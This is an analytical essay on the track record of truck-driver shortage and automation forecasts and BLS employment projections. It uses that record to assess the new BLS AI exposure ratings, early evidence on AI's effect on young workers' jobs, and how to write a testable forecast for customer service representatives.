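In October 2025 the association changed its argument. Costello told its annual conference that the country had "a quality problem around drivers, much more so than an absolute number", according to Overdrive's *DOT's Duffy killed the 'driver shortage' narrative* (2025). The association's president, Chris Spear, said, "We don't lack people with CDLs" (commercial licenses). The same month, the shortage dropped out of the American Transportation Research Institute's annual list of the industry's top concerns for the first time in 21 years. More than 4,200 people answered the survey behind the list, according to FleetOwner's *Lawsuit crisis surges as economy continues to dominate trucking industry concerns*.

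Politics had a good deal to do with the change. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy was trying to remove about 200,000 holders of non-domiciled licenses from the industry, which would have put an association that had spent years asking for more drivers in an awkward position. Duffy argued that Americans would fill the jobs and that drivers without proper licenses had been pushing rates down by working for less. Owner-operators had long made a similar complaint about cheap labor.

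Trucks then became scarce, and rates began to climb in November 2025. *J.B. Hunt Signals a Trucking Rebound Is for Real* (Black, 2026) linked the increase to the crackdown on foreign drivers. Costello had correctly predicted in October 2025 that any recovery would come from a smaller supply of trucks rather than more freight, and he told Trucking Dive that the license and language rules were one cause. A year later, *Why This Trucking Recovery Is Different* (Lockridge, 2026) quoted him calling the recovery "all supply driven". Truckload volumes were flat through August 2026 and about 8.6 percent below their 2022 peak.

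Recruiting has become a worry again. In a spring survey, a record 58.1 percent of drivers were looking for another driving job, up from 46.8 percent a year earlier (Transport Topics, *Trucking Turnover Risk Rises With Freight Rebound*, 2026). In September, carriers ranked the driver shortage and turnover above the economy as concerns (Guthrie, *Driver shortage and turnover outpace economic concerns in 2026 Carrier Survey*, 2026). The same two firms ran both surveys, and one is a marketing agency that helps carriers recruit. Respondents to the research institute's October survey, which reaches a wider range of people, ranked fuel prices first, followed by lawsuits, safety scores and insurance (FleetOwner, *Trucking industry's greatest concern*, 2026).

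None of this supports the old forecasts. The association expected growing freight and retiring drivers to cause the gap, but it came from a four-year slump that drove carriers out of business, followed by a change in government policy. The 2017 edition forecast a shortage of more than 174,000 drivers for this year. That would equal about 12 percent of payroll employment at for-hire trucking firms, yet those firms have lately added few jobs and hardly raised pay, although freight prices have risen fast enough to cover larger raises. If carriers really cannot find drivers, pay should rise sharply during 2027 and draw people back into trucking.

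### Vacancies that would vanish with the jobs

The association did not expect driverless trucks to ease the shortage. In 2015 Costello and Suarez thought driverless trucks were "years away" from being a normal part of the industry, and in 2019 Costello and Karickhoff said they were "decades away". Between 2015 and 2019, newspapers were predicting that trucking jobs would disappear in about ten years. The association's caution has held up so far, although driverless runs began in Texas only six years after the 2019 edition.

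Other people combined the two forecasts, arguing that if the country was running out of truckers, machines could take over the work without hurting anyone. The Fortune article about the shortage used pictures from Waymo, Nikola and Uber, which were all developing new kinds of truck at the time. Torc cited the association's 2019 and 2021 shortage reports in its 2025 sheet on how driverless trucks would affect workers, two years after the association had cut its estimate to 60,000 or less. In June 2026 an annual logistics report still presented driverless trucks as a long-term answer to the shortage, according to FleetOwner's *What a supply chain 'Forged in Disruption' will mean for trucking* (2026).

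The argument has a hole in it. By the association's account, the vast majority of missing drivers are in long-haul truckload, which is the work driverless trucks would do. Displaced long-haul drivers could not move into those vacancies, because the machines would be filling them. Let N be the number of long-haul drivers, V the number of unfilled jobs and *a* the share of the work that machines take over. Carriers need N + V drivers before automation and (1 − *a*)(N + V) after it. Subtracting what they need afterwards from the N drivers they have gives:

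Displaced drivers = *a* × N − (1 − *a*) × V

The shortage reduces displacement by (1 − *a*) × V, so the protection shrinks as automation spreads. With Fortune's 500,000 long-haul drivers, it works out like this:

| Share of long-haul work automated | No shortage | 51,000 unfilled jobs | 174,500 unfilled jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50,000 displaced | 4,100 | 0 |
| 50% | 250,000 | 224,500 | 162,750 |
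| 90% | 450,000 | 444,900 | 432,550 |

A real shortage of 51,000 drivers would offset almost all the job losses from a small rollout of automated trucks and hardly any from a large one. If there was no shortage, someone who trusted the forecast of 174,500 would have put the losses from automating half the work about 87,000 too low. The International Transport Forum similarly subtracted 800,000 unfilled jobs from its estimate of displaced drivers.

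High turnover encouraged a similar overestimate of how quickly carriers could automate without layoffs. A single carrier that loses more than 90 percent of its drivers a year could automate quickly without laying anyone off, but those drivers leave mainly for other carriers, and they would have fewer places to go if all the carriers were automating. Long-distance truckload employs roughly 410,000 people. At 92.7 percent turnover, about 380,000 of them would leave their employer in a year, but at the 18 percent rate that Burks and Monaco found, only about 74,000 would leave truck driving. Drivers who switch to local work would add to the 74,000 for as long as local employers were hiring. Fewer drivers also quit when jobs are scarce, and turnover was 39 percent in 2009 and 2010.

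Turnover would absorb job losses most slowly in the best driving jobs. Viscelli expected driverless trucks to threaten about 83,000 linehaul drivers at less-than-truckload and parcel companies. At the 11.8 percent annual turnover typical of less-than-truckload carriers, an employer that stopped hiring would need five and a half years to halve its workforce without layoffs.

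## The official ten-year projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics kept projecting slow growth in truck driving while newspapers forecast the end of the occupation and the American Trucking Associations forecast a growing shortage of drivers. Its projection for heavy truck drivers was probably 11 percent growth for 2012–22, and later editions have mostly projected 4 to 6 percent over ten years. Employment grew a good deal faster than that. The bureau still came far closer than anyone who forecast mass job losses, but mainly because it assumed that past trends would continue.

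### From the whole economy down to the driver

The Bureau of Labor Statistics makes its ten-year projections from the top down, in six steps. Its basic method has hardly changed since the late 1970s.

1. Labor force. Analysts start from the Census Bureau's population projections and estimate what share of each age, sex, race and ethnic group will work or look for work.
2. The economy. They feed the labor force into a commercial model to project GDP, assuming full employment in the final year.
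3. Final demand. They divide GDP among the products that households, businesses and governments buy. Part of the price of a sweater goes to the companies that transported it.
4. Industry output. From tables of what each industry buys from the others, they work out how much each must produce.
5. Industry employment. Equations relate an industry's hours of work to its output, its wages relative to its prices, and a time trend that stands in for technological change.
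6. Occupations. Analysts project each occupation's share of the jobs in each industry, then multiply that share by the industry's employment.

Suppose an industry has a million employees, 60 percent of them drivers. If the bureau projects 5 percent growth for the industry and leaves the share unchanged, the projected number of drivers rises from 600,000 to 630,000. If an analyst thinks driverless trucks will cut the share to 57 percent, the projection falls to 598,500, a slight decline in drivers even though the industry grows.

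The time trend in the fifth step comes from past data, and there were practically no driverless trucks to affect that data until 2025. Driverless trucks can therefore affect the projection only if an analyst departs from the past trend, either by raising the industry's productivity or by lowering the drivers' share. The bureau's analysts read articles, interview experts and look at outside projections, and one of the five reasons they may give for changing a share is that machines will take over a task. But the bureau also acknowledges that its projections "implicitly assume that relationships exhibited in the past will continue to hold".

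### Growth, projected and actual

Two editions published in the period of the automation forecasts have now come due, and both were too low.

The 2012–22 edition projected 11 percent growth in heavy truck drivers, which appears to have been too low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later estimated that there were 2,192,300 in 2022, including the self-employed. Growth of 11 percent would mean there were about 1,975,000 in 2012, but the same series shows only 1,958,800 in 2018. The OEWS count, which covers only employees, rose 29 percent from May 2013 to May 2023, and that is probably a fair guide to the true growth.

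Even if changes in the occupation code and the survey's estimation method accounted for a third of the measured growth, the remaining 19 percent would be well above the projected 11 percent.

The 2014–24 edition was less accurate. The bureau projected 6.5 percent growth for all occupations and seems to have expected slightly less for heavy truck drivers. It counted 2,235,100 of them for 2024, 14 percent more than in 2018. That six-year increase was more than twice the growth the bureau had projected for all occupations over ten years.

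The bureau projected 4 percent growth, or 89,300 jobs, for 2022–32. By 2024 the occupation had already added 42,800 jobs, nearly half of the projected increase. The 2024–34 projection is coincidentally also 4 percent and 89,300 jobs, but from a higher starting point.

In its newest projections, published on August 27, 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics forecasts that total employment will grow by only 3.5 percent from 2025 to 2035, compared with 10.9 percent over the previous decade. Transportation and material moving occupations, the group that includes truck drivers, are projected to grow by 4.3 percent. Heavy truck drivers would gain around 96,000 jobs if their employment grew at the same rate as the group's, about the same gain as in the previous edition. The bureau expects online shopping to keep adding shipments and deliveries. It published AI exposure categories separately, alongside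 the projections.

### What the bureau assumed about driverless trucks

The bureau has said very little publicly about how its projections account for driverless trucks. Its handbook entry for 2024–34 cites demand for freight and does not mention them. The projected 4 percent growth could mean that the analysts expected almost no driverless trucks, or that they expected some but thought growing freight would more than make up for them. Readers of the handbook cannot tell which, though the two would call for different reactions if Aurora's fleet grew quickly.

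Outside the projections, the bureau's commissioner considered long-haul drivers the most at risk and expected more jobs in last-mile delivery, according to Fleet Owner's *Fewer drivers risk losing jobs over truck automation, study says* (2019). Viscelli had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. But the officials' research did not estimate how many jobs would be lost, so the projections had no such estimate to include.

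Frey and Osborne complained that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections lag behind technology. Handel addressed this criticism in his 2022 study for the bureau. He thought it important to look for occupations where the bureau had underestimated change after 2008 and was still projecting gradual change for the next decade.

The complaint is plausible, since a method built on past relationships will be slow to reflect a new one. But the delay helped the truck-driver projection, because an analyst in 2016 who accepted developers' launch dates for self-driving trucks would have lowered drivers' projected share of trucking jobs and made the projection less accurate.

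### Openings are not new jobs

The bureau expects 237,600 openings a year for heavy truck drivers from 2024 to 2034. Only about 8,900 of these, fewer than one in 25, would come from the 89,300 new jobs it projects for the decade. The rest would arise because drivers retire, stop working or move to another occupation.

The bureau estimates these departures with two statistical models fitted to household survey data. One gives the chance that a worker with certain characteristics will leave the labor force, and the other the chance that the worker will move to a different occupation. A driver who leaves one carrier for another creates no opening in this sense, however much trouble it causes the first carrier. Roughly:

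Openings per year = *s* × N + (change in jobs ÷ 10)

Here N is average employment over the decade and *s* is the share of workers who leave the occupation each year. The published figures imply that *s* is about 10 percent.

By this formula, heavy truck driving could lose 500,000 jobs over the decade, more than a fifth of its total, and still have about 149,000 openings a year.

The 237,600 figure may also be too high. The bureau has to use the departure rate for the household survey's broader group of drivers, which includes people who deliver parcels and pizzas. Those drivers probably change occupation more often than people who paid for a commercial license.

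The bureau's openings figure counts only the positions that new entrants will take up, but people often misread it. Developers such as Torc have quoted it when arguing that demand for drivers will grow, and others treat openings as vacancies that nobody can fill.

The annual figure can also be misreported as a total for several years. Garner-Bunch (2026), in *Skilled trades study projects 241,000 truck driver openings by 2030*, reported a projection by the nonprofit Bring Back the Trades of more than 241,000 openings for heavy truck drivers. The bureau's 2022–32 edition projected 241,200 openings a year. The match suggests that the nonprofit, or its source, presented one year's openings as a multi-year total. At the bureau's current rate, there would be about 950,000 openings in the four years from 2027 to 2030.

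### Insight or extrapolation?

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Methods of Projections Evaluation*, the bureau tests its projections against a "naive model", which assumes that every occupation keeps the same share of total employment for ten years. The bureau compares how far each method's projected shares were from the actual shares.

The bureau publishes results in these evaluations only for the transportation and material moving group as a whole, not for heavy truck drivers separately. The errors in this table are in percentage points of total employment.

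| Edition | Projected growth, all occupations | Actual growth | Bureau's miss on transportation jobs | Naive model's miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–16 | 10.4% | 3.6% | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 2008–18 | 10.1% | 6.7% | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 2012–22 | 10.8% | 13.2% | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 2014–24 | 6.5% | 12.9% | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics did not evaluate its 2010–20 projections because of the pandemic. The growth columns mostly reflect the business cycle. The bureau blamed the 2007–2009 recession for the first miss and the slow recovery for the second. It attributed the 2012–22 miss to low unemployment and a labor force that grew faster than expected. Because the bureau assumes full employment in the final year, it projects too much growth for decades that end in a weak labor market, and it does not try to predict which decades those will be.

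The bureau's projections did worse for transportation. In three of the four editions, assuming no change in the group's share would have been more accurate, and in the other the two were about equally accurate.

The bureau appears to have projected a fall in transportation's share of employment when the share rose. The naive model assumes no change, so its miss of 0.20 points for 2014–24 equals the distance the share moved. That move was almost certainly upward, given the growth in trucking, delivery and warehouse work. Since the bureau missed by 0.30 points, it must have projected a fall of about 0.10 points. The same reasoning gives a projected fall of about 0.12 points for 2012–22. In the 2025–35 edition, the bureau projects that the group will grow faster than total employment, so it now expects the share to rise, after a decade in which it did.

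Across all occupations, the bureau's projections were slightly more accurate than the naive model's. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24 reports a total error of 19.6 points for the bureau, about 7 percent less than the naive model's 21.1, and the bureau was closer for 475 of 820 detailed occupations. The bureau did not improve on the naive model for truck driving, however.

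The bureau also reports that it correctly projected growth or decline 86 percent of the time for 2014–24. But 18 of the 22 major groups grew, so predicting growth for all of them would have been right 82 percent of the time. The bureau projected a decline for two groups, and four declined.

Predicting which occupations will grow faster than the economy is harder. The Bureau of Labor Statistics was right 58 percent of the time for 2004–14, 52 percent for 2008–18 and 67 percent for 2012–22.

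Outside assessments are scarcer and mostly agree that the bureau is better at predicting the direction of change than its size. Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, found that the bureau had historically underestimated the total shift between occupations by a factor of two to three. His examples include data scientists, whose numbers grew by 553 percent against a projected 23 percent, and retail sales workers, whose numbers began to fall after 2014 although the bureau had expected them to be stable. The retail example is the relevant one for truck drivers because the bureau missed the start of a decline in a very large occupation. Rosenthal (1999), who ran the projections office at the time, judged in *The quality of BLS projections* that the bureau had projected broad trends fairly accurately but had not become more accurate over the years.

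### The trend as a baseline

The bureau tests its projections against crude rules, and anyone forecasting a technology's effect on jobs could start with one. This table applies several such rules to the May 2015 OEWS count of 1,678,280 heavy truck drivers and compares the results with the 2,062,040 counted ten years later. The first row shows the kind of forecast that was popular at the time.

| Rule applied in 2015 | Drivers in May 2025 | Error |
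|---|---|---|
| Half the jobs disappear | 839,000 | 1,223,000 too low |
| The 2007–15 trend continues | 1,659,000 | 403,000 too low |
| No change | 1,678,000 | 384,000 too low |
| Growth of 6.5%, the bureau's rate for all jobs | 1,787,000 | 275,000 too low |
| The 2011–15 trend continues | 2,191,000 | 129,000 too high |

Every simple forecasting rule was much more accurate than the forecast of steep job losses. The simple rules' results differ by more than half a million jobs, mainly because they start from different years. The most accurate did well partly by luck, because 2011 was near the bottom of a slump and nobody should expect a recovery to last fourteen years. Forecasters who use a trend as a baseline should therefore try more than one period and give the range.

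Trend rules can predict decline as well as growth, and extending the 2009 trend for telemarketers would have predicted the later collapse in their employment. But such rules cannot predict the first fall in an occupation that has been growing, and the automation forecasters were trying to predict such a fall for truck drivers. The bureau's method beat their forecasts over a decade with hardly any driverless trucks on the road, which is little evidence of how well it would perform in a decade with thousands.

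The bureau would also be slow to detect such a fall, because it takes each occupation's share of an industry's jobs from OEWS, where changes in those shares appear late.

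## What the trucking forecasts imply for today's AI exposure measures

On August 27, 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics released new ten-year projections and began rating occupations' exposure to AI as low, moderate, high or very high. The ratings don't include a date or a number of jobs, so anyone who reads them as a forecast repeats the mistake that readers made with Frey and Osborne's probabilities. But trucking is an imperfect guide to what happens next, because forecasters wrote about the end of the truck driver when hardly any truck could drive itself, whereas hundreds of millions of people already use the kind of AI that the new ratings measure.

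### How the bureau makes its four categories

The bureau combined five outside measures, which it describes in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. Three of them estimate what AI could do in theory:

- Felten, Raj and Seamans asked survey respondents whether ten applications of AI were related to the abilities that jobs require.
- Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, whose ratings first appeared in 2023, had people and the model GPT-4 judge whether a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a task takes.
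- Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang had an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, rate tasks by the same rule.

The other two measures come from records of how people used AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, produced one, and Microsoft produced the other from conversations with its Copilot assistant.

The five scores use different scales, so the bureau replaces each with a percentile rank, the share of occupations that scored lower in the same source. It then takes the medians of the three theoretical ranks and of the two usage ranks, and a clustering algorithm sorts occupations with similar pairs of medians into the four categories. For example, an occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.90 and usage ranks of 0.10 and 0.30 has medians of 0.35 and 0.20. Those medians would be the same if the 0.90 were 0.40, so one outlying source has limited effect.

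However, ranks don't show how much of a job AI can do. If AI became able to do twice as much of every job, every occupation would keep its rank and probably its category. The technology news site TechInformed counted 206 occupations in the "very high" group, about a quarter of the 831 that the bureau rated. That group would be about the same size whether AI could do a tenth of the work in those occupations or nearly all of it.

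### From task ratings to records of use

Eloundou and her colleagues gave a task 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would require extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks. For example, a job with ten tasks of equal length, of which three score 1, four score 0.5 and three score 0, has an exposure of 50 percent. If AI exactly halved the time on every task it could help with, the worker would save 15 percent of the week with the model alone and 35 percent once the extra software was built. The 50 percent score therefore does not mean that the raters thought AI could eliminate half the jobs.

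Anthropic counts a task as covered only if Eloundou and her colleagues thought a model could speed it up and people or other software use Claude for it often enough at work. Tasks that Claude does with a person count half as much as tasks it does by itself. By this measure, AI covers 75 percent of computer programmers' work and 67 percent of data entry keyers', with customer service representatives in between. In computing and mathematical occupations as a whole, models could in theory speed up 94 percent of the work, but only 33 percent is covered. About 30 percent of American workers have jobs with no coverage.

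Neither company can see whether a user works in the occupation in question. Someone who asks Claude to draft a contract may be a lawyer or a landlord.

Three of the five measures also rely on the same test of exposure, whether AI could halve the time a task takes. Eisfeldt and her colleagues produced their own ratings but used Eloundou's rule, and Anthropic uses Eloundou's ratings to decide which tasks can count. If that test is poor, all three measures share the flaw.

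### Why truck drivers moved down the list

Frey and Osborne gave heavy truck drivers a 0.79 probability of computerisation in 2013, which put them in the high-risk group. Truck drivers rank far lower in measures built on language models. Microsoft's researchers analyzed 200,000 Copilot conversations from 2024 and published the 40 highest-scoring and 40 lowest-scoring occupations, and heavy truck drivers are on neither list. Anthropic's measure shows no coverage for motorcycle mechanics, who also scored 0.79 in 2013, or for dishwashers, whom Frey and Osborne's group had labelled automatable. Truck drivers probably have little or no coverage too, and most likely belong in the bureau's "low" category.

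Truck drivers need not score exactly zero on AI exposure in theory, because a language model can help with the paperwork for a load. O*NET OnLine rates checking that paperwork as important as inspecting the load to see that it is secure, at 91 out of 100 for each.

Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, matched the 2013 scores with Microsoft's, and the two diverge most for physical work:

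| Occupation | Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Microsoft, from Copilot use in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Switchboard operators | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Forklift and industrial truck operators | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| Technical writers | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| Logging equipment operators | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Dishwashers | 0.77 | 0.02 |

The columns use different units, so only the rankings within each column are meaningful. Frey and Osborne asked about any computer-controlled equipment, including robots and vehicles, while the newer researchers mostly asked about software that reads and writes. Truck drivers fell in the rankings because the question changed, even though driverless trucks began carrying freight in Texas during the same years. The bureau warns that a "low" rating does not mean an occupation is safe from future technology, and that warning applies directly to long-haul drivers.

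### What has happened in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of losses comes from ADP, which handles payroll for about one in six American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen ranked occupations by AI exposure and tracked employment by age. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations had fallen 16 percent relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for changes at each employer. Experienced workers showed no such decline.

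In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) put the gap at 19 percent in June 2026, up from 15 percent a year earlier on the same simpler measure. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of young workers fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose about 10 percent in the other three. Dividing 89 by 110 gives 0.81, which is a gap of 19 percent. About half of the gap comes from falling employment in the exposed occupations, and the rest from growth they missed.

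This has barely shown up in total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of the sample in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). Across all ages, employment since ChatGPT's release has grown by 1.1 percent a year in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 2.0 percent a year in the least exposed fifth.

Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more. Kaymak (2026), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations, especially among the young, because people were taking longer to find work. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found no clear rise in unemployment, but they could have missed a difference smaller than about one percentage point. They did find that 22- to 25-year-olds were starting jobs in exposed occupations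 at a rate 14 percent lower than in 2022, a result that was barely statistically significant.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), whose figures now run to early 2026, compares occupations by how much their exposure to AI grew as models improved. The number of workers under 30 fell by about 9 percent in the quarter of occupations where exposure grew most and rose by 3 percent in the quarter where it grew least. The decline in the first group extended to young workers without a bachelor's degree, whose numbers fell by about 15 percent.

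#### Reasons to doubt that AI is the cause

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compared the recent decline in young workers' employment in exposed industries with declines in earlier decades. They measured how far that employment had fallen relative to other industries, then subtracted the same figure for older workers. The resulting relative decline was about 16 percent from 2022 to the end of 2025. It was about 15 percent around the 2001 recession and about 18 percent around the 2008–09 recession, when language models could not have been the cause.

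In the earlier episodes, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, while this time their employment seems to have held up. AI could therefore have played a part, but the pattern has appeared twice before without AI, which makes it much weaker evidence of AI's effect than it first looked.

The results also depended on the method. In the government's household survey, young workers' relative decline was about 12 percent when Meng and Chen added up national employment. When they gave each combination of occupation, state and month equal weight, it was about 2 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before many people used generative AI, and that their payroll sample shows larger gaps than national surveys do.

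In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant jump in unemployment among new graduates in the summer of 2026. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking generally raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the finding.

The most useful studies follow individual employers, because they can separate firms that adopted AI from firms that did not, but their results conflict. According to the Stanford lab's survey of the research, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at American firms that adopted AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but it was no stronger at firms that encouraged their staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler traced the fall in junior hiring to remote work instead.

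The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers online freelancing, a market that adjusts faster. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one platform had fallen by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent. Other researchers found that demand for machine learning programmers rose by 24 percent.

#### Older workers, whole occupations and pay

Broady and colleagues compared the occupations at the two ends of Microsoft's ranking. From 2019 to 2024, employment grew 4 percent in the most exposed group and fell about 1 percent in the least exposed. Average pay rose about 22 percent in the most exposed group and about 25 percent in the least exposed. The pandemic hit in-person work hardest and the data stop in 2024, so this comparison is a weak test of AI's effects.

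They also rechecked Frey and Osborne's scores. Among the matched occupations, employment fell by an average of 3 percent in the high-risk group and 6 percent in the moderate-risk group, the opposite of the expected order. But these averages are not weighted by occupation size, and employment of fashion and other models, a small occupation scored at 0.98, rose by 131 percent. Without that occupation, average employment in the high-risk group also fell by about 6 percent.

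The evidence is mixed on whether AI has affected pay or employment more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had so far adjusted the number of young workers more than their base pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), writing for the investment firm Apollo in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, studied 321 occupations and estimated that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 percent lower in highly exposed jobs, with no detectable effect on employment. Their figure for service workers, a drop of 24.3 percent, is so large that something besides AI probably contributed.

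Together, the studies provide fairly good evidence that young people now find it harder to get into exposed occupations, but poor evidence for any particular estimate of how much of that difficulty is due to AI. Identifying the cause was also a problem with carriers' payrolls after 2022. In that case, a count of driverless trucks was enough to rule out automation, but nobody can rule out AI with a similar count.

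### Which of the trucking errors recur

Exposure measures still include no date by which jobs would be affected. The bureau has been much more careful than Frey and Osborne were, and it lists what its exposure categories do not forecast, including employment, wages and the chance that employers adopt AI. The theoretical ratings also describe AI as it was no later than mid-2023. Public forecasts that do include a date tend to be hard to test for other reasons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in May 2025 that AI could wipe out roughly half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. That period ends in 2030, but because he said "could", smaller losses would not prove him wrong, and the federal occupation codes have no group for entry-level white-collar jobs.

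The "3.5 million truckers" error can recur with today's AI exposure measures. "Computer programmers", who top Anthropic's list at 75 percent, are a separate and much smaller category in federal statistics than software developers. A reporter who applied the 75 percent to everyone who writes code would overstate the number of affected workers several times over. Equal shares of occupations can also contain very different shares of workers. In the Stanford lab's payroll sample, the most exposed fifth of occupations held 38.3 percent of the employees and the least exposed fifth held 6.4 percent.

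The International Transport Forum had to assume how fast carriers would buy driverless trucks. Exposure measures contain no such assumption, but readers often add one by assuming that AI will soon do everything it could do. Usage measures make that mistake less likely because they show the gap. In computing jobs, exposure is 94 percent when measured by what AI could do and 33 percent when measured by actual use. Usage data have their own bias, since early customers of Claude and Copilot may use AI more than the average office does.

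The scores leave out demand, as most of the trucking forecasts did. The Stanford lab acknowledges that its exposure measures do not account for how demand responds when AI makes work cheaper. The bureau rates both customer service representatives and web developers "very high", but according to TechInformed it projects that by 2035 employment will fall 5 percent for customer service representatives and grow nearly 4 percent for web developers. All five of the bureau's sources also treat a job as a set of separate tasks, so they miss cases in which one task that AI cannot do holds back the rest.

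Only the misuse of shortage claims has no real equivalent in today's AI exposure measures, because none of the five includes a forecast of how many people will want the work.

### Where the comparison with trucking breaks down

Replacing truck drivers required redesigned vehicles, state permission and a safety case. An insurance company that wants AI to answer customers' questions may need a software subscription and a few months of work on its systems. It can also try the AI on one kind of question, keep its staff on hand and expand if that goes well. Obstacles such as privacy law, old databases and the need for a person to check the results remain, but they seem smaller, and an employer can often overcome them without waiting for a supplier to redesign a machine.

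Partial automation also saves more labor in an office than in a truck. A self-driving truck with an observer aboard saves no labor, but if software does a third of the work of thirty clerks, twenty can do the rest. Much office work, though not all, can be divided this way.

AI has also improved faster than driverless trucks did. AI systems solved 4.4 percent of the problems on SWE-Bench, a test made from real software faults, in 2023 and 71.7 percent in 2024. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Seven years after Starsky's run with an empty cab, only a few dozen driverless trucks were in service. The trucking forecasters overestimated what machines would soon be able to do, but exposure ratings based on the AI of mid-2023 very likely underestimate what it can do already.

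Carriers adopted driverless trucks so slowly that the forecasts of what would happen to drivers afterwards remain untested. The trucking record shows how long adoption can take when hardware, regulators and manufacturers are involved, but not what happens to employment once a machine that can do the job has spread. For office work, adoption of AI is well under way and the main open question is its effect on jobs, which cannot be answered from the trucking record.

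Trucking is also only one case, and people often choose it because the forecasts failed so visibly. Anthropic's researchers mention another failure, in which an influential estimate held that about a quarter of American jobs were vulnerable to offshoring, but most of those jobs kept growing for a decade. Frey and Osborne scored switchboard operators 0.96, and their number fell 47 percent between 2019 and 2024, so someone who chose that case would draw the opposite lesson. A fair sample would have to include forecasts of both kinds, picked without knowing how they turned out.

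### An exposure rating rewritten as a forecast

Customer service representatives answer questions and handle complaints, mostly by phone or in writing. The bureau rates their exposure "very high", and Anthropic's measure puts coverage at roughly 70 percent. Neither is a forecast, so it would be a mistake to multiply 70 percent by the number of representatives and conclude that 1.8 million jobs will be lost.

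Customer service representatives are easy to define as a group because they have their own federal occupation code, 43-4051, and the OEWS survey counts them every year. According to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*, their number fell by 130,180, or 4.8 percent, in the year to May 2025, to about 2.58 million. A forecast of their employment could use May 2030 as its target date.

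Simple rules give a baseline, as they did for truck drivers. If employment didn't change, there would be 2.58 million jobs in 2030. The bureau's projected decline of 5 percent over ten years, spread evenly, would leave about 2.52 million. If the loss of 4.8 percent a year continued, only 2.02 million would remain. The bureau projects a loss of 141,800 jobs over the decade, only slightly more than employers cut in the year to May 2025. Its analysts wrote in slides presented to the National Academies that they build AI into the projections "conservatively" (Bureau of Labor Statistics). Similar caution worked well for truck drivers, but employment in this occupation is already falling.

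A forecaster who wants to use the exposure figure has to add what it leaves out:

Jobs in 2030 = jobs in 2025 × (1 + growth in customer contacts) × (1 − labor saved per contact)

Labor saved per contact is the product of three numbers: the share of working time spent on covered tasks, the share of that time at employers who automate those tasks after May 2025, and the share of the automated time that automation saves after subtracting the time people spend checking answers and taking over hard calls.

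| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time in covered tasks | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Of that, at employers who newly automate | 20% | 35% | 60% |
| Time really saved | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Labor saved per contact | 7% | 15% | 29% |
| Growth in customer contacts | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Representatives in May 2030 | 2.52 million | 2.31 million | 1.91 million |
| Change from May 2025 | −2% | −10% | −26% |

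Only the first row is based on data. The adoption, saving and growth figures are illustrative guesses, and readers can substitute their own. If cheaper service led customers to make 25 percent more contacts instead of 5 percent, the middle case would end with about 2.75 million representatives, more than in 2025.

The forecast could then read: "OEWS will show about 2.3 million customer service representatives for May 2030, with an 80 percent chance that the figure is between 1.9 and 2.5 million, provided that total US employment is no lower than in May 2025." A count of 2.55 million would mean the forecaster expected too much displacement, and a count of 1.8 million too little. If a recession cut total employment below its May 2025 level, the forecast would not be scored. The bureau will probably publish the figure in 2031, and the estimate will include some employers' answers from late 2027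 because it pools three years of responses.

The headcount alone would not show that AI was responsible, because companies also move call centers abroad. The forecaster should name in advance a survey that records which employers let AI resolve customers' requests without a person. The middle case assumes that employers accounting for about a third of the covered work will have started doing this by 2030. If the headcount were 2.3 million but the survey showed only a tenth, the forecast would have predicted the headcount correctly but explained it incorrectly.
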